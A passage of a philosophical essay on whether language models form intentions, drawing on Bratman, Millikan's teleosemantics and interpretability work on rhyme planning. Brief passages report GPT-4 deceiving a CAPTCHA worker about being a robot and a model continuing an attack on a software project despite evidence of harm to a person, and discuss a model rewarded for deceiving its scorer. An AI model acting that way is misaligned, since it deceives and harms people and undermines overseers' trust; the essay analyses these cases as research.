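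The evidence for planning is that a feature for the rhyme activates features for suitable words, much as having an end leads to choosing means, and that "rabbit" then constrains the words before it. Williams's abstract on PhilPeople describes the states as like intentions in many "perhaps surprising" respects but different from human intentions in important ways. In the interview, Williams added that the question may not have a yes-or-no answer and that current models may be borderline cases.

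Some of these verdicts now seem a little generous, because function vectors turned out to depend on the format of the examples, and open models do much of their steering towards a rhyme only in the last few words of the line. But Williams and colleagues have since argued, in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, that all three kinds of intention philosophers have thought necessary for making art may already arise in some generative models.

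The low mark for commitment is only one bad result out of five, but it is an important one because, on Bratman's theory, commitment distinguishes an intention from a desire. Someone's wish to live by the sea one day is directive, distant and abstract, but it isn't an intention if she hasn't decided to do it. A state with those three properties but no commitment would be better described as something like a desire.

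### Two words at once

Williams gives the low mark mainly because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and both seem to have influenced what followed. The network never chose between them as a person chooses between Denmark and Thailand for a holiday. It produced probabilities, and on another run the sampling step might have picked a different word.

Bratman's paper describes a closely matching case. An ambidextrous player is playing two video games at once, each of which requires her to guide a missile into a target. She gets a reward for hitting either target. However, the games are linked so that she can't hit both, and if both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. She knows this, but each target is so difficult that trying for both gives her the best chance of hitting one. If she hits target 1, she does so intentionally, since she wanted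 to hit it, aimed at it and succeeded through skill.

Bratman concludes that she intended to hit neither target, even though she hit target 1 intentionally. Her attitude to both targets was the same, so if she intended to hit one, she intended to hit the other. She would then have had two intentions that she knew to be incompatible, which would be irrational, but her strategy was sensible. On Bratman's account, she intended something like trying to hit each target. The case is meant to refute the "Simple View", that whoever does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

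Bratman argues that the player intentionally hits the particular target she hits, because she aims at each one separately, adjusting each missile by watching its own target. He contrasts her with someone who fires a single gun at two targets standing close together, hoping to hit either, and who intentionally hits only "one of the two".

The couplet could be like either case. If the "rabbit" and "habit" states each steer the line towards their own word, the model resembles the player with two hands, and by Bratman's reasoning it intends neither word. If a state for the rhyme steers the line, and its influence merely spreads to the two words, the model resembles the shooter with one gun. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as the end, which suggests that the "rabbit" state helps steer the line. Either way, the rhyme is the best candidate for something the model intends,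 since either word would achieve it.

Hugh McCann disagrees that the player intends neither target. He objects that Bratman has to explain her behavior by adding a further state that resembles intending but isn't. McCann would rather say that she intends to hit both, and that the demand for consistency can be overridden when there is good reason. Núñez's *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (2020) offers a norm that people who agree with McCann could accept. It forbids someone who intends one outcome from also intending a second if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player complies because she isn't confident that aiming at target 2 will hit it, so she can aim at both and leave open which one, if either, she hits. If target 2 were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, intending to hit both would be self-defeating.

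Unlike the player, who has two hands, the model has only one line to write. Once it had written "was like a starving", it couldn't sensibly end on "habit", just as it couldn't have sensibly ended on "rabbit" after "was a powerful". So the model can keep both endings open at the line break, but it can't go on pursuing both, because the words that help one ending get in the way of the other. Núñez's norm is about what an agent believes, and a model may have no beliefs about this, but the line can have only one ending whatever the model believes.

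Richard Holton has proposed that people can have *partial* intentions. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one of his examples, in which a fallen tree is blocking a driveway. The owner plans to lever it out of the way and, if that fails, to cut it up, then to drag it away with a car, and finally to call a removal service. Holton says that the owner partially intends each of these. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with saying instead that the owner has one full intention, to try levering first and then go down the list. In the same way, the model could partially intend "rabbit" and "habit", or fully intend to rhyme and have "habit" as a fallback. The model did write "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", which fits the fallback reading. But a fallback plan includes an order and a condition for moving on, and two features that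 are active together don't amount to either.

### Does the written word settle it?

A bias toward one outcome doesn't become a commitment just because random sampling is removed. The couplet experiment involved no randomness, because the program always took the most probable token. But an outcome can be predictable without being chosen, just as one side wins a tug of war without anyone choosing the winner. If the network has no state that settles on one outcome, making its output predictable doesn't create such a state.

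Randomness doesn't rule out commitment, either. Somebody who can't decide between two equally good holidays may toss a coin. She commits to one when she accepts the result and starts looking for flights.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that sampling gives a model's outputs "indeterminacy, not authorship". The sampling step alone clearly isn't a choice. But neither is a coin flip used to pick a holiday, and the person still settles on the holiday through what they do afterwards. Keshet thinks nothing that happens after sampling in a language model qualifies, partly because the paper uses a stronger notion of commitment than Bratman's. It is about moral responsibility, which requires an agent to regard an action as her own and be able to stand by it or disown it. A model could lack that and still settle questions in Bratman's sense.

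Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model repeatedly continues from its own random choices, so it could learn to treat them as settled.

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) treats a model's rich internal state as an intention that "collapses" irreversibly into a single sequence of words. On Bratman's theory, however, a state in which several incompatible options are still open hasn't settled anything, and an intention would begin as the options narrow. One of Vera's proposed measures, "intention entropy", could still help show when that happens. It is meant to apply entropy, the standard measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread, to the internal state. If it fell sharply before the model wrote the word that ruled out "habit", the network would have settled the question before writing that word.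 If it fell only afterwards, the question would have been settled mostly by the written word.

Once "like" is part of the text, the network can't delete it and has to continue from it. The text then does some of what Bratman expects of an intention, because it requires a comparison and rules out continuations that would have made sense a moment earlier. But "like" alone doesn't determine that the comparison will be with a rabbit, since a wolf could be just as hungry. The rhyme and the "rabbit" state have to determine that. So the activations and the text each seem to do part of the settling in the couplet.

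### Early choices that no later layer corrects

A network might also settle on a word within a single step, as its layers compute one token. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, calls a pattern of this kind *prolepsis*. Early layers select an answer, particular attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it, even if it is wrong.

Jacopin looked for the pattern in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to supply the last word of a four-line verse. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "about" and injected one for "around", at one position in the prompt at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at almost every position, but jumped to 46% at the last one. The effect was greatest at the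 last position in 70% of 136 such tests.

In the first version of the paper, Jacopin called that position the "planning site" and said it matched the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. He published a corrected version in July 2026. Interventions work at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word, and further experiments showed that intervening at the line break did nothing in these models. Jacopin also found that one exploratory analysis had read the features from the wrong place in the network, although no causal result depended on it. He no longer claims that only transcoder features can reveal planning, since Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes with a simpler method. He now says only that six other methods failed in these experiments.

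With the correction, "early" means only that the commitment comes early in the stack of layers. The network makes it while working out the word in question, which is the last possible moment in the text. In Williams's terms, the commitment is closer to an intention to click one's fingers now than to a plan for the summer.

The evidence about depth is also thin. In Gemma, suitable rhyming words appear at layer 14 and persist to the output. In Llama, which rhymes unreliably, they appear at around layers 11 to 14 and then fade. Jacopin suggested that networks search for a word in about their first 16 layers and commit to it only if they have more layers after that. The corrected version presents this as a hypothesis, which is fair, because Gemma and Llama come from different companies and differ in much more than depth.

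Even if the pattern is real, the absence of any correction differs from the stability Bratman has in mind. A stone rolling downhill may hold its course, but it can't change course for a good reason. The traveller keeps her plan because reconsidering it usually isn't worth the trouble, but she would reconsider if her train were cancelled. A language model has no occasion to reconsider within a single step, because no new text reaches the network between its first layer and its last.

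One of Jacopin's own results suggests that the choice of rhyme isn't very stable. Jacopin compared it with the recall of facts, such as the capital of a country. When an intervention pushed the network slightly away from a fact, the next one or two layers absorbed the push. Even small pushes on the rhyme had an effect, shifting the attention heads roughly in proportion to the strength of the push. So although later layers don't reverse the choice of rhyme, they don't protect it from disturbance as they do a recalled fact.

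### Does a plan grow firmer as the text grows?

If a language model reconsiders, it has to do so between one token and the next. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, studied how a model's information about its later output changes over a response. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random people in the UK, in centimetres, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers, with each sequence beginning from a different height. The researchers then tested how well the activations at each comma predicted the number eight tokens later, about three guesses ahead.

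Early in the sequences, the activations predicted those numbers poorly, but later they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. The researchers attribute this to a subtle difference between a prompt written by a person and the text a model would write itself, which leaves the model uncertain at first about what sort of response is called for. As its own text builds up, the context becomes more familiar, and the plan shifts and then settles. The "false first steps" in the title refer to this early stage.

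A second experiment tested whether the early steps are worse. The models saw 64 random numbers with a certain average and had to continue the series. Their first numbers tended to be too low, and they corrected this later. The researchers then gave the models 64 of their own numbers instead. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the random numbers and 9.4 after its own. But Llama's first number came clearly closer to the true average in only three of the seven conditions and moved further away in two, and none of the differences for Qwen was statistically significant.

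The first experiment is better evidence for growing foresight than for growing commitment. Nobody intervened on the activations, so the result doesn't show that the early state causes the later numbers. The models also always chose the most probable token, which can make them repeat themselves. A series that fell into a loop would become highly predictable without any planning, like the output of the model that always produces 0, 2, 4, 6.

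If the explanation is right, however, a model could become committed to a course without a lasting internal state that keeps it there. Each new number would narrow down what the model writes next, and the accumulated text would keep it on course. People's plans can become more fixed in a similar way, since someone who has bought a ticket and packed has fewer options than before. But she could also explain why, having done so, it makes sense to go. A model that keeps going because its own text has become familiar has no such reason to stay on course, and it would continue just as steadily if its first steps had been bad.

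### Written plans

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents often keep written plans during long tasks. A written plan can specify one option even when the activations represent several, and the network can read it at later steps. When software condenses an agent's record into a summary, the old activations are lost, but the plan remains if the summary includes it.

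Millière and Buckner discuss an early example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model had asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in writing, the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then gave the worker a deceptive answer. Millière and Buckner see a limited analogy with an intention to deceive, but point out that a human set the overall goal. On Bratman's theory, this isn't a serious obstacle to calling it an intention, because people often form intentions to carry out somebody else's instructions.

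It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 lied *because* of the plan it had written. The situation that led it to write the plan could also have led it to lie without one. To find out, researchers would have to change the written plan, keep everything else the same and see whether GPT-4's answer changed.

Keshet argues that written reasoning makes no difference, because a reasoning model produces each step by the same statistical process as any other text. On Keshet's account, the model chooses between candidate answers by how likely they are, how often they come up or how some outside procedure scores them. Some systems do work this way. If a program collects ten answers and keeps the most common, the program, rather than the model, settles on the answer. But within one chain of reasoning, a model can also write out two options, compare them and continue with one. The argument that this can't be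 deliberation because the network produces every token in the same way looks like another case of the redescription fallacy.

The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project are evidence about longer tasks. The model started from a written summary, with none of its earlier activations, and still continued the attack. Text was evidently enough for it to continue a course of action from one session to another.

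The model could also change course in response to an explicit instruction or a practical obstacle, but evidence that it would harm a real person did not stop it. Unlike a network that can't revise its answer within a step, it resembles a burglar who gives up when he can't open the window, but not when he thinks of the family asleep upstairs. The burglar has an intention that responds to reasons, although the wrong ones.

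However, the model may not have been keeping to a plan. The summary also described the task and the situation that had led to the attack, so the model could have worked out the same plan again each time. An agent that reconsidered everything at every step and always reached the same conclusion would seem just as persistent, but on Bratman's theory it would lack the commitment that saves people from having to keep reconsidering.

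In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had to find its way across a grid to a goal. It chose good moves less often when the grid was larger or the goal was further away. When it reasoned in writing, its internal representations shifted from the broad structure of its surroundings towards information about its next move. The text may have held the longer plan, so that the activations only had to represent the next step. But the same shift could also occur in an agent that had no longer plan and was just preparing to move. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. Friedman and Duede think nearly the opposite, that methods for finding intentions inside a network are too fragile unless they are grounded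 in behaviour. Testing for commitment, at least, requires observing behaviour over time, because a snapshot of the activations can't show whether a model would stick to its plan.

Bratman's cases of equally good options suggest a way to distinguish keeping to a plan from working it out again. Researchers could give an agent two routes to a goal that it takes about equally often, and let it write down which one it will take. They could then restart it with the written plan left intact, removed from its record, or changed to the other route. If the agent followed whichever route was in its record, and split evenly between them when neither was, the written plan would be determining its choice. Researchers could also make the rejected route slightly better, and then much better. A committed agent would normally keep to its plan despite the small improvement but reconsider for the large one.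 An agent that treated the plan as one consideration among many would often switch even for the small improvement, since the routes were equally good to begin with.

If an agent passed, its commitment would be stored in its text and would not need to be present in its activations while it wasn't acting on the plan. The commitment would still depend on the network, because a written plan that nobody consults doesn't commit anyone to anything. The version with the swapped plan raises a further difficulty, since the agent might follow a route it had never chosen. A person who finds an unfamiliar appointment in her diary may well keep it, but she can also ask herself whether she ever decided to go.

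## What training history says about a model's goals

When Anthropic's researchers injected a state for "rabbit" into a language model writing a poem about rain, the line ended on "a timid hare". The state failed if its job was to produce a particular word, but succeeded if its job was to bring in a certain sort of animal. We can't determine from steering experiments which job it had. According to teleosemantic theories, the answer depends on the state's history, which for a language model means its training.

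### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan developed one of the most influential of these theories. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines the *proper function* of a kind of thing as, roughly, what earlier examples of it did that explains why there are still more of them. The eyeblink reflex goes off whenever something comes too close to the eye, usually when there is no danger. Its function is still to keep things out of the eye, because the few times it did so explain why we have it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that accounts of function that leave out history can't deal properly with things that are unable to perform their functions, such as a malformed heart that has never pumped blood. We couldn't tell from its present abilities that it ought to pump.

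Millikan argues that a state with no history of its own can still get a function from the mechanism that produces it. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has met before, its skin produces a new pattern. The pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon, because a mechanism with that function produced it to suit that background. Similarly, someone's desire to climb Mount Everest backwards can have a function even if nobody has wanted this before. So a "rabbit" state in a new couplet could have a function too, if training gave one to the mechanism behind it.

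On Millikan's account, what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that produce and use it. My belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard helps me stay dry, in the way beliefs normally help, only if the umbrella is there. The belief is therefore descriptive, and it is true if the umbrella is there. A state is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it into bringing about what it represents. Desires are directive even if most of them go unfulfilled and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be fulfilled. Ward's criterion for directive representation concerned what a state could bring about, whereas Millikan's also depends on why the state exists.

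Some simple signals are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, her call brings the chicks running, and we can suppose that evolution favoured the call only for this effect. The call is then a command, roughly "come here and eat". But it gets the chicks fed only if there is food, so it is also a report, roughly "here's food". The call leads straight to action, without the chicks forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. A honeybee's dance similarly reports where the nectar is and sends other bees to it.

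Millikan thinks human intentions are probably of this kind too. If my brain already uses a representation of what I am going to do to guide my actions, it would be wasteful to build another for planning around them. Unlike the hen's call, an intention would have the same content as a command and as a report. This largely agrees with cognitivism about intention, though Millikan treats it as a possible fact about brains, not as part of the meaning of "intention".

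The "rabbit" state seems to have this double role, since it both predicts the end of the line and steers the line towards it. But in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of teleosemantics, combined with Millikan's claim about simple representations, implies that every representation has both roles. If so, having both wouldn't make the "rabbit" state any more like an intention than like a belief.

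### Learning instead of evolution

Language models don't evolve by natural selection as hens do. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory is easier to apply to them because it allows functions to come from learning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the three processes that Shea thinks can produce functions: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Each makes some behaviours persist because of their results. A result counts as a success if results of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour.

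The history of a behavior identifies its goal fairly precisely. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past. The habit was reinforced because these things were usually flies, or at least food, not because they were small and black. A frog that catches a black pellet has therefore failed, although its tongue did exactly what it always does.

Training changes a language model's weights, and the weights produce a particular state each time the model runs. Training can give a function to the mechanism that produces states at line breaks, and each new state can inherit a function from that mechanism, as in the chameleon example.

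### Two histories for "rabbit"

In pretraining, the network predicts text that somebody else has already written. Suppose that training kept a mechanism for representing rhymes at the line break because it made the last word of the next line easier to predict. The mechanism helped only when that line ended in the rhyme it represented, so in Millikan's terms its states are descriptive. When the model later writes its own couplet, the same kind of state pushes the line towards "rabbit", but this push played no part in why training kept the mechanism. It is a side effect, like the thumping of a heart, which is useful to doctors but isn't what hearts are for.

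The "rabbit" feature may not even have a descriptive function at the line break. If it appears there only because the network uses the same weights there as at the end of the line, then it has a function only at the end of the line.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the couplet itself and a scorer grades it. Suppose a rhyme state leads the model to write "like a", which lets the line end sensibly on "rabbit", and the couplet gets a high score because it rhymes. Training then strengthens the weights that produced the whole sequence. If this happens often enough, the mechanism persists partly because it makes lines rhyme, and making them rhyme becomes part of its function.

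Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws a similar distinction between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a system learns to match answers that its trainers supply. Both kinds of system learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning their usefulness for getting something else. Butlin says the resulting systems exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. When a language model writes, its earlier words become part of its later input, so "like a" can be valuable for what it allows the model to write next. In pretraining, the model's guess never becomes part of the text, so the model has no such effects to exploit.

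*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games and developed an internal representation of the board. That representation plausibly has the function of tracking the pieces. But nothing in the training favoured winning, since the model had to predict the losers' moves as well as the winners'. If its developers had then rewarded it for winning, some of its internal states might have gained the function of helping it win.

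The possible histories of the "rabbit" state therefore support different descriptions:

| Why the mechanism produces the state at the line break | Function of the state there | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights are useful elsewhere in the line | None | Nothing |
| It helped to predict rhymes that other people wrote | To indicate how the line will end | The line ends in another way |
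| Lines that it helped to rhyme got higher scores | To make the line rhyme | The line doesn't rhyme |

More than one row can apply to the same model. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and flight is now one of their functions. Likewise, a rhyme state could begin as a forecast in pretraining and persist through reinforcement learning because of its effects. It would then both forecast the rhyme and help bring it about, which is the double role Millikan suggests for human intentions, and its content would be the same in both roles.

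No published experiment shows that this happened to the "rabbit" state. Signs of planning are stronger in models with instruction training than in versions with only pretraining, but instruction training often mixes reinforcement learning with imitation of good answers. Imitation is still prediction of somebody else's text, so by itself it wouldn't make a state directive. To separate the two, researchers could further train three copies of one pretrained model. One copy would imitate rhyming couplets, another would get rewards when its own couplets rhymed, and a third would get rewards at random. If the rhyme state gained influence over the middle of the line only in the copy rewarded for rhyming, that would be good evidence for a directive function.

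In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod doubts that a procedure as comparatively marginal as later training could determine whether a model represents the world. Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, and GPT-3 could already hold a conversation without any later training. But training that adds little to a model's abilities can still change the function of a mechanism, because it can determine which of the mechanism's effects explain why it persists. Later training has also become less marginal, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a 2026 blog post about their paper.

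A function sets a standard for failure, but a system that has a function can't necessarily notice when it fails. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) makes this distinction for statements of fact. A model's training text reflects corrections that people made in the past, but a new error can be corrected only if there is some current way for it to affect what the model produces. The distinction also applies to aims. The "rabbit" state could have the function of producing a rhyme even if the model never checks whether the line rhymed, whereas we would expect a person who intended a rhyme to notice that she had missed it.

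### Is the goal a word, a rhyme, a reward or a state of the world?

Critics of teleosemantics often object that functions are indeterminate. The habit that got frogs flies also got them food, so the same history seems to fit either description of what the habit is for. A model's couplet allows at least as many descriptions of what the model was aiming at, since a line that ends in "rabbit" also rhymes, earns a reward and perhaps pleases a user.

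The word and the rhyme may both be goals. Training rewarded many different rhymes, which need not have included "rabbit", so the general mechanism is for rhyming. The state it produces after "grab it" can still have the more specific function of ending this line on "rabbit", much as a chameleon's new pattern has the function of hiding the animal against this particular background. Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the details of Millikan's theory answer the common objections about novel states and about indeterminate or multiple functions. For this to apply to "rabbit", though, the state must favor that word over other rhymes. If it promotes "habit" equally, its function may only be to produce some suitable rhyme.

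Saying how each part of a model contributes to reward is more informative than saying that the goal is high reward. Reward drives every change that reinforcement learning makes, but if that made high reward the goal, then by similar reasoning every organ in the body would have the single function of reproduction. The heart contributes to reproduction by pumping blood, and a rhyme state contributes to reward by producing a rhyme. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes as a dogma the hypothesis that we can think of all goals as maximising a reward signal.

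*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests another reason not to equate the goal with the reward number. It treats reward as a sign whose meaning is a preference ordering. If one scorer gives 1 for a rhyme and 0 otherwise, and another gives 10 and 5, both rank rhymes higher. More generally, replacing a utility function U with aU + b, where a is positive, leaves the order of the options unchanged. But this is about what the reward means, and a model needn't acquire the goal that its developers meant the reward to express.

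Suppose the scorer checks spelling instead of sound, so it accepts "cough" as a rhyme for "though". The model is then rewarded because the last letters match. On Shea's account, the resulting state would have the function of producing matching letters, and it would be working properly when it paired those two words, even if the developers wanted words that sound alike. A state could even have the function of getting high scores as such, if it got them by representing the scorer and adapting to whatever currently scored well. Establishing that requires evidence about the particular training process, since all reinforcement learning uses rewards.

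The couplet's outcome is a piece of text, so the "rabbit" state could be directed at the word without representing any animals. But if GPT-4 meant to get a man with chest pain to seek medical help, its goal concerned something outside the text, and it is disputed whether a system that only handles text can represent such things. Reynolds reports Ruyant's conclusion that these models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, not the world.

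Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have kept it because carrying that information was useful. The information can arrive indirectly, just as people can learn about uranium from what others say and write. For the second condition, they rely mainly on training with human feedback. When people reward true answers, an answer's success depends on how the world is. In areas where people are usually right, the truth of the answers helps explain the rewards, even though people can reward only what they believe to be true.

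Grindrod agrees that pretraining alone doesn't meet the second condition. A model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing, and the training procedure would be the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow some exceptions, such as the board in Othello.

Williams asks whether a model's internal states could represent things in the world by resembling them. In a *structural correspondence*, relations between internal states match relations between other things. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produced similar activations in three language models. But such matches are easy to find. The distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity might happen to match the distances between some asteroids without the frog representing asteroids. Williams therefore requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal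 relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the external ones. Mallory points out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads compute relations between activations, which gives the network a way to use them.

Merullo and colleagues' work on capital cities, which Williams describes, suggests that models do use some of these relations. The researchers extracted the change in activations that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases. Even so, the relation might match the way people write about countries, and match the political facts only because people mostly write the truth.

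A model's training history affects whether we count an output as a success or a failure. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is still a success for a model with only pretraining, because it is still the most likely next word, but it is now a failure for a model that was rewarded for true answers. Williams suggests an experiment to find out whether a model relies on its activations' correspondence to the facts or to the statistics of text. In cases where the two differ, researchers would adjust the activations to fit one or the other and see which change improved performance more. Australia might be such a case, if texts mention it more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

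Evidence that a model represents facts about Poland doesn't show that it has goals concerning Poland. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They note that goals have a different direction of fit from factual statements, but leave open what this could add to the model's representations. In SayCan, the robot's successes and failures didn't train the language model, so they couldn't have shaped the functions of its states.

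Their 2026 post describes newer systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of actions. At least some internal states persist in these systems because they help to choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". This is the clearest way for training history to give a model a goal outside text. They add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because its history is so unlike ours. If so, its goal might not be exactly a word, a rhyme or anything else we have a name for.

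### An identical model with no history

Donald Davidson imagined a lightning bolt that strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did. But he has no past, so on a strict teleosemantic theory his states have no functions, and he has no beliefs or intentions. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory.

It is easy to construct a language-model version. Before training, a program fills a network with random numbers. By an absurd coincidence, these could be exactly the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network would write the same couplet about the starving rabbit, and every steering experiment would give the same result, yet its "rabbit" state would have no function. (An ordinary copy of Haiku's weights isn't like this. People copy a model because of what it does, so its copies plausibly inherit its history,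 much as a reprinted recipe inherits the original's purpose.)

Defenders of the theory can accept the conclusion. They may say that without a history, nothing makes "habit" a mistake and "rabbit" a success, even if we can't help seeing it that way. They can add that the theory is meant to explain actual minds, which don't appear by accident, and that Swampman would start to acquire functions as soon as he began to learn.

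A theory of intention has more trouble with a less extreme coincidence, in which two networks have identical weights, one after pretraining alone and the other after reinforcement learning on couplets. On a historical account, the "rabbit" state might be only a forecast in the first network but also an aim in the second, even though the two would respond identically to every prompt and intervention. This difference is useless if we ascribe intentions to predict what a system will do, but it may still matter if we want to know whether an outcome was a success or a failure for the system itself. In practice, history does help with prediction, because we rarely know everything about a network, and what training rewarded is a good guide to what it will do in untested situations.

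### Functions from the people who use a model

The 2026 conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes explaining an AI system's functions without appealing to its training history. AI systems are artefacts, so their functions may come from the people who design, deploy or use them. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its *deployment function*, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer those questions.

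A component can have a function even if its designers don't know it exists. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, forming those plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted it to do. In the same way, a feature in a neural network can have a function that no engineer has thought of.

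Deployment functions still allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, because a part can fail to make its contribution. According to the abstract, they suit interpretability research better than training history does, since researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for. They also avoid the Swampman problem, because the accidental copy of Haiku would gain functions as soon as someone used it to write poems.

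The proposal has awkward results, though, as an account of a model's own intentions. Suppose one person uses a model to write couplets and another uses the same model to guess how human poets finished theirs. The "rabbit" state's function would be to produce an ending for the first user and to predict one for the second, with no difference inside the network. A tool's function can reasonably depend on its user, but then the purpose comes from outside the model, as an arrow's direction comes from the archer in Aquinas's comparison. The abstract is about what internal states represent and doesn't claim that they are intentions.

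Deployment functions are also a poor guide to goals that nobody wanted a model to have. If reinforcement learning had rewarded a model for deceiving its scorer, a state that produced deception might have the function of deceiving on a historical account, but on the deployment account it would be a malfunctioning part of an honest assistant. Someone trying to predict the model's behaviour would want to know what the state consistently brought about, whatever users wanted.

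### Words can have meaning without an intention behind them

Grindrod argues that the words a model writes can have meaning even if the model has no mental states. If an ant's track in the sand happens to spell a sentence, the ant hasn't used the sentence. Bender and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" on similar grounds. Grindrod replies that words get their meaning from a shared language, and that a model can take part in that language without meeting the conditions for having meaningful thoughts.

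On Millikan's theory of language, people keep using a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers. That usefulness helps explain where "rabbit" appears in the training text, and a model learns from those patterns when to write it. The model's "rabbit" therefore belongs to the same lineage as ours, unlike the shape in the sand, since the usefulness of words played no part in producing that shape. Grindrod adds that a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one probably doesn't qualify either, because it captures too little of why people use the words they do.

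Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's account of names. Some people, the *producers*, know the thing a name refers to and can add to what others know about it. *Consumers* only pick up the information that goes with the name, but they still use the name to refer, as everyone alive does with "Aristotle". Language models would be consumers of every name they use. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, so Grindrod has to drop this requirement.

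If Grindrod is right, when a model writes "rabbit", the word can refer to rabbits even if the model doesn't intend to refer to anything. Likewise, the sentence "I'm going to end this line with 'rabbit'" expresses an intention in English whether or not the model that wrote it had one. A "Back in five minutes" sign on a shop door means the same thing even if the owner has forgotten about it and gone home for the night.

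## Ascribing intentions from behaviour, and to what

If words can have meaning without an intention behind them, a sensible sentence from a language model is weak evidence that the model intended anything. Interpretationists hold that a system has an intention if the best overall explanation of everything it does involves ascribing that intention to it, and that there is no further question of whether the intention is really there.

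### The intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. In practice she assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, and works out what it ought to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*, and held that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, has beliefs and desires. He thought these were real, not just a convenient fiction. In one of his examples, Martians who know physics perfectly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. Unless they also see that he is placing an order, they miss that countless other movements would have led to the same purchase. Dennett finds this flexibility in behaviour, whereas Ward's criterion for directive representation requires something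 similar of an internal state.

Donald Davidson arrived at a similar view by asking how we could come to understand a speaker whose language we don't know. To work out what her words mean, we need to know what she believes, and vice versa. Davidson concluded that we have to assume that most of her beliefs are true and that her actions mostly make sense in the light of them. It follows that we can't ascribe intentions one at a time. If we ascribe to a model the intention to end a line on "rabbit", we should also be able to ascribe to it the beliefs that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and that it is writing a couplet. If it denied both when asked, the ascription would lose most of its support.

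Desires and beliefs depend on each other. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, says that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this kind of account to a software agent built on a language model. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it acted in ways that tended to produce a successful party, given what it had observed of its simulated world.

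Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), use three criteria to judge whether an explanation is good enough. It has to predict accurately, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does better, since it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and probably want more tomorrow. An earlier version of their paper adds Davidson's condition that the explanation must treat the system as rational.

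By these criteria, "the model wants its lines to rhyme" is a promising explanation. It is easy to apply, and it predicts what will happen if we change "grab it" to "night". But its accuracy varies, because some models rhyme much less reliably than others.

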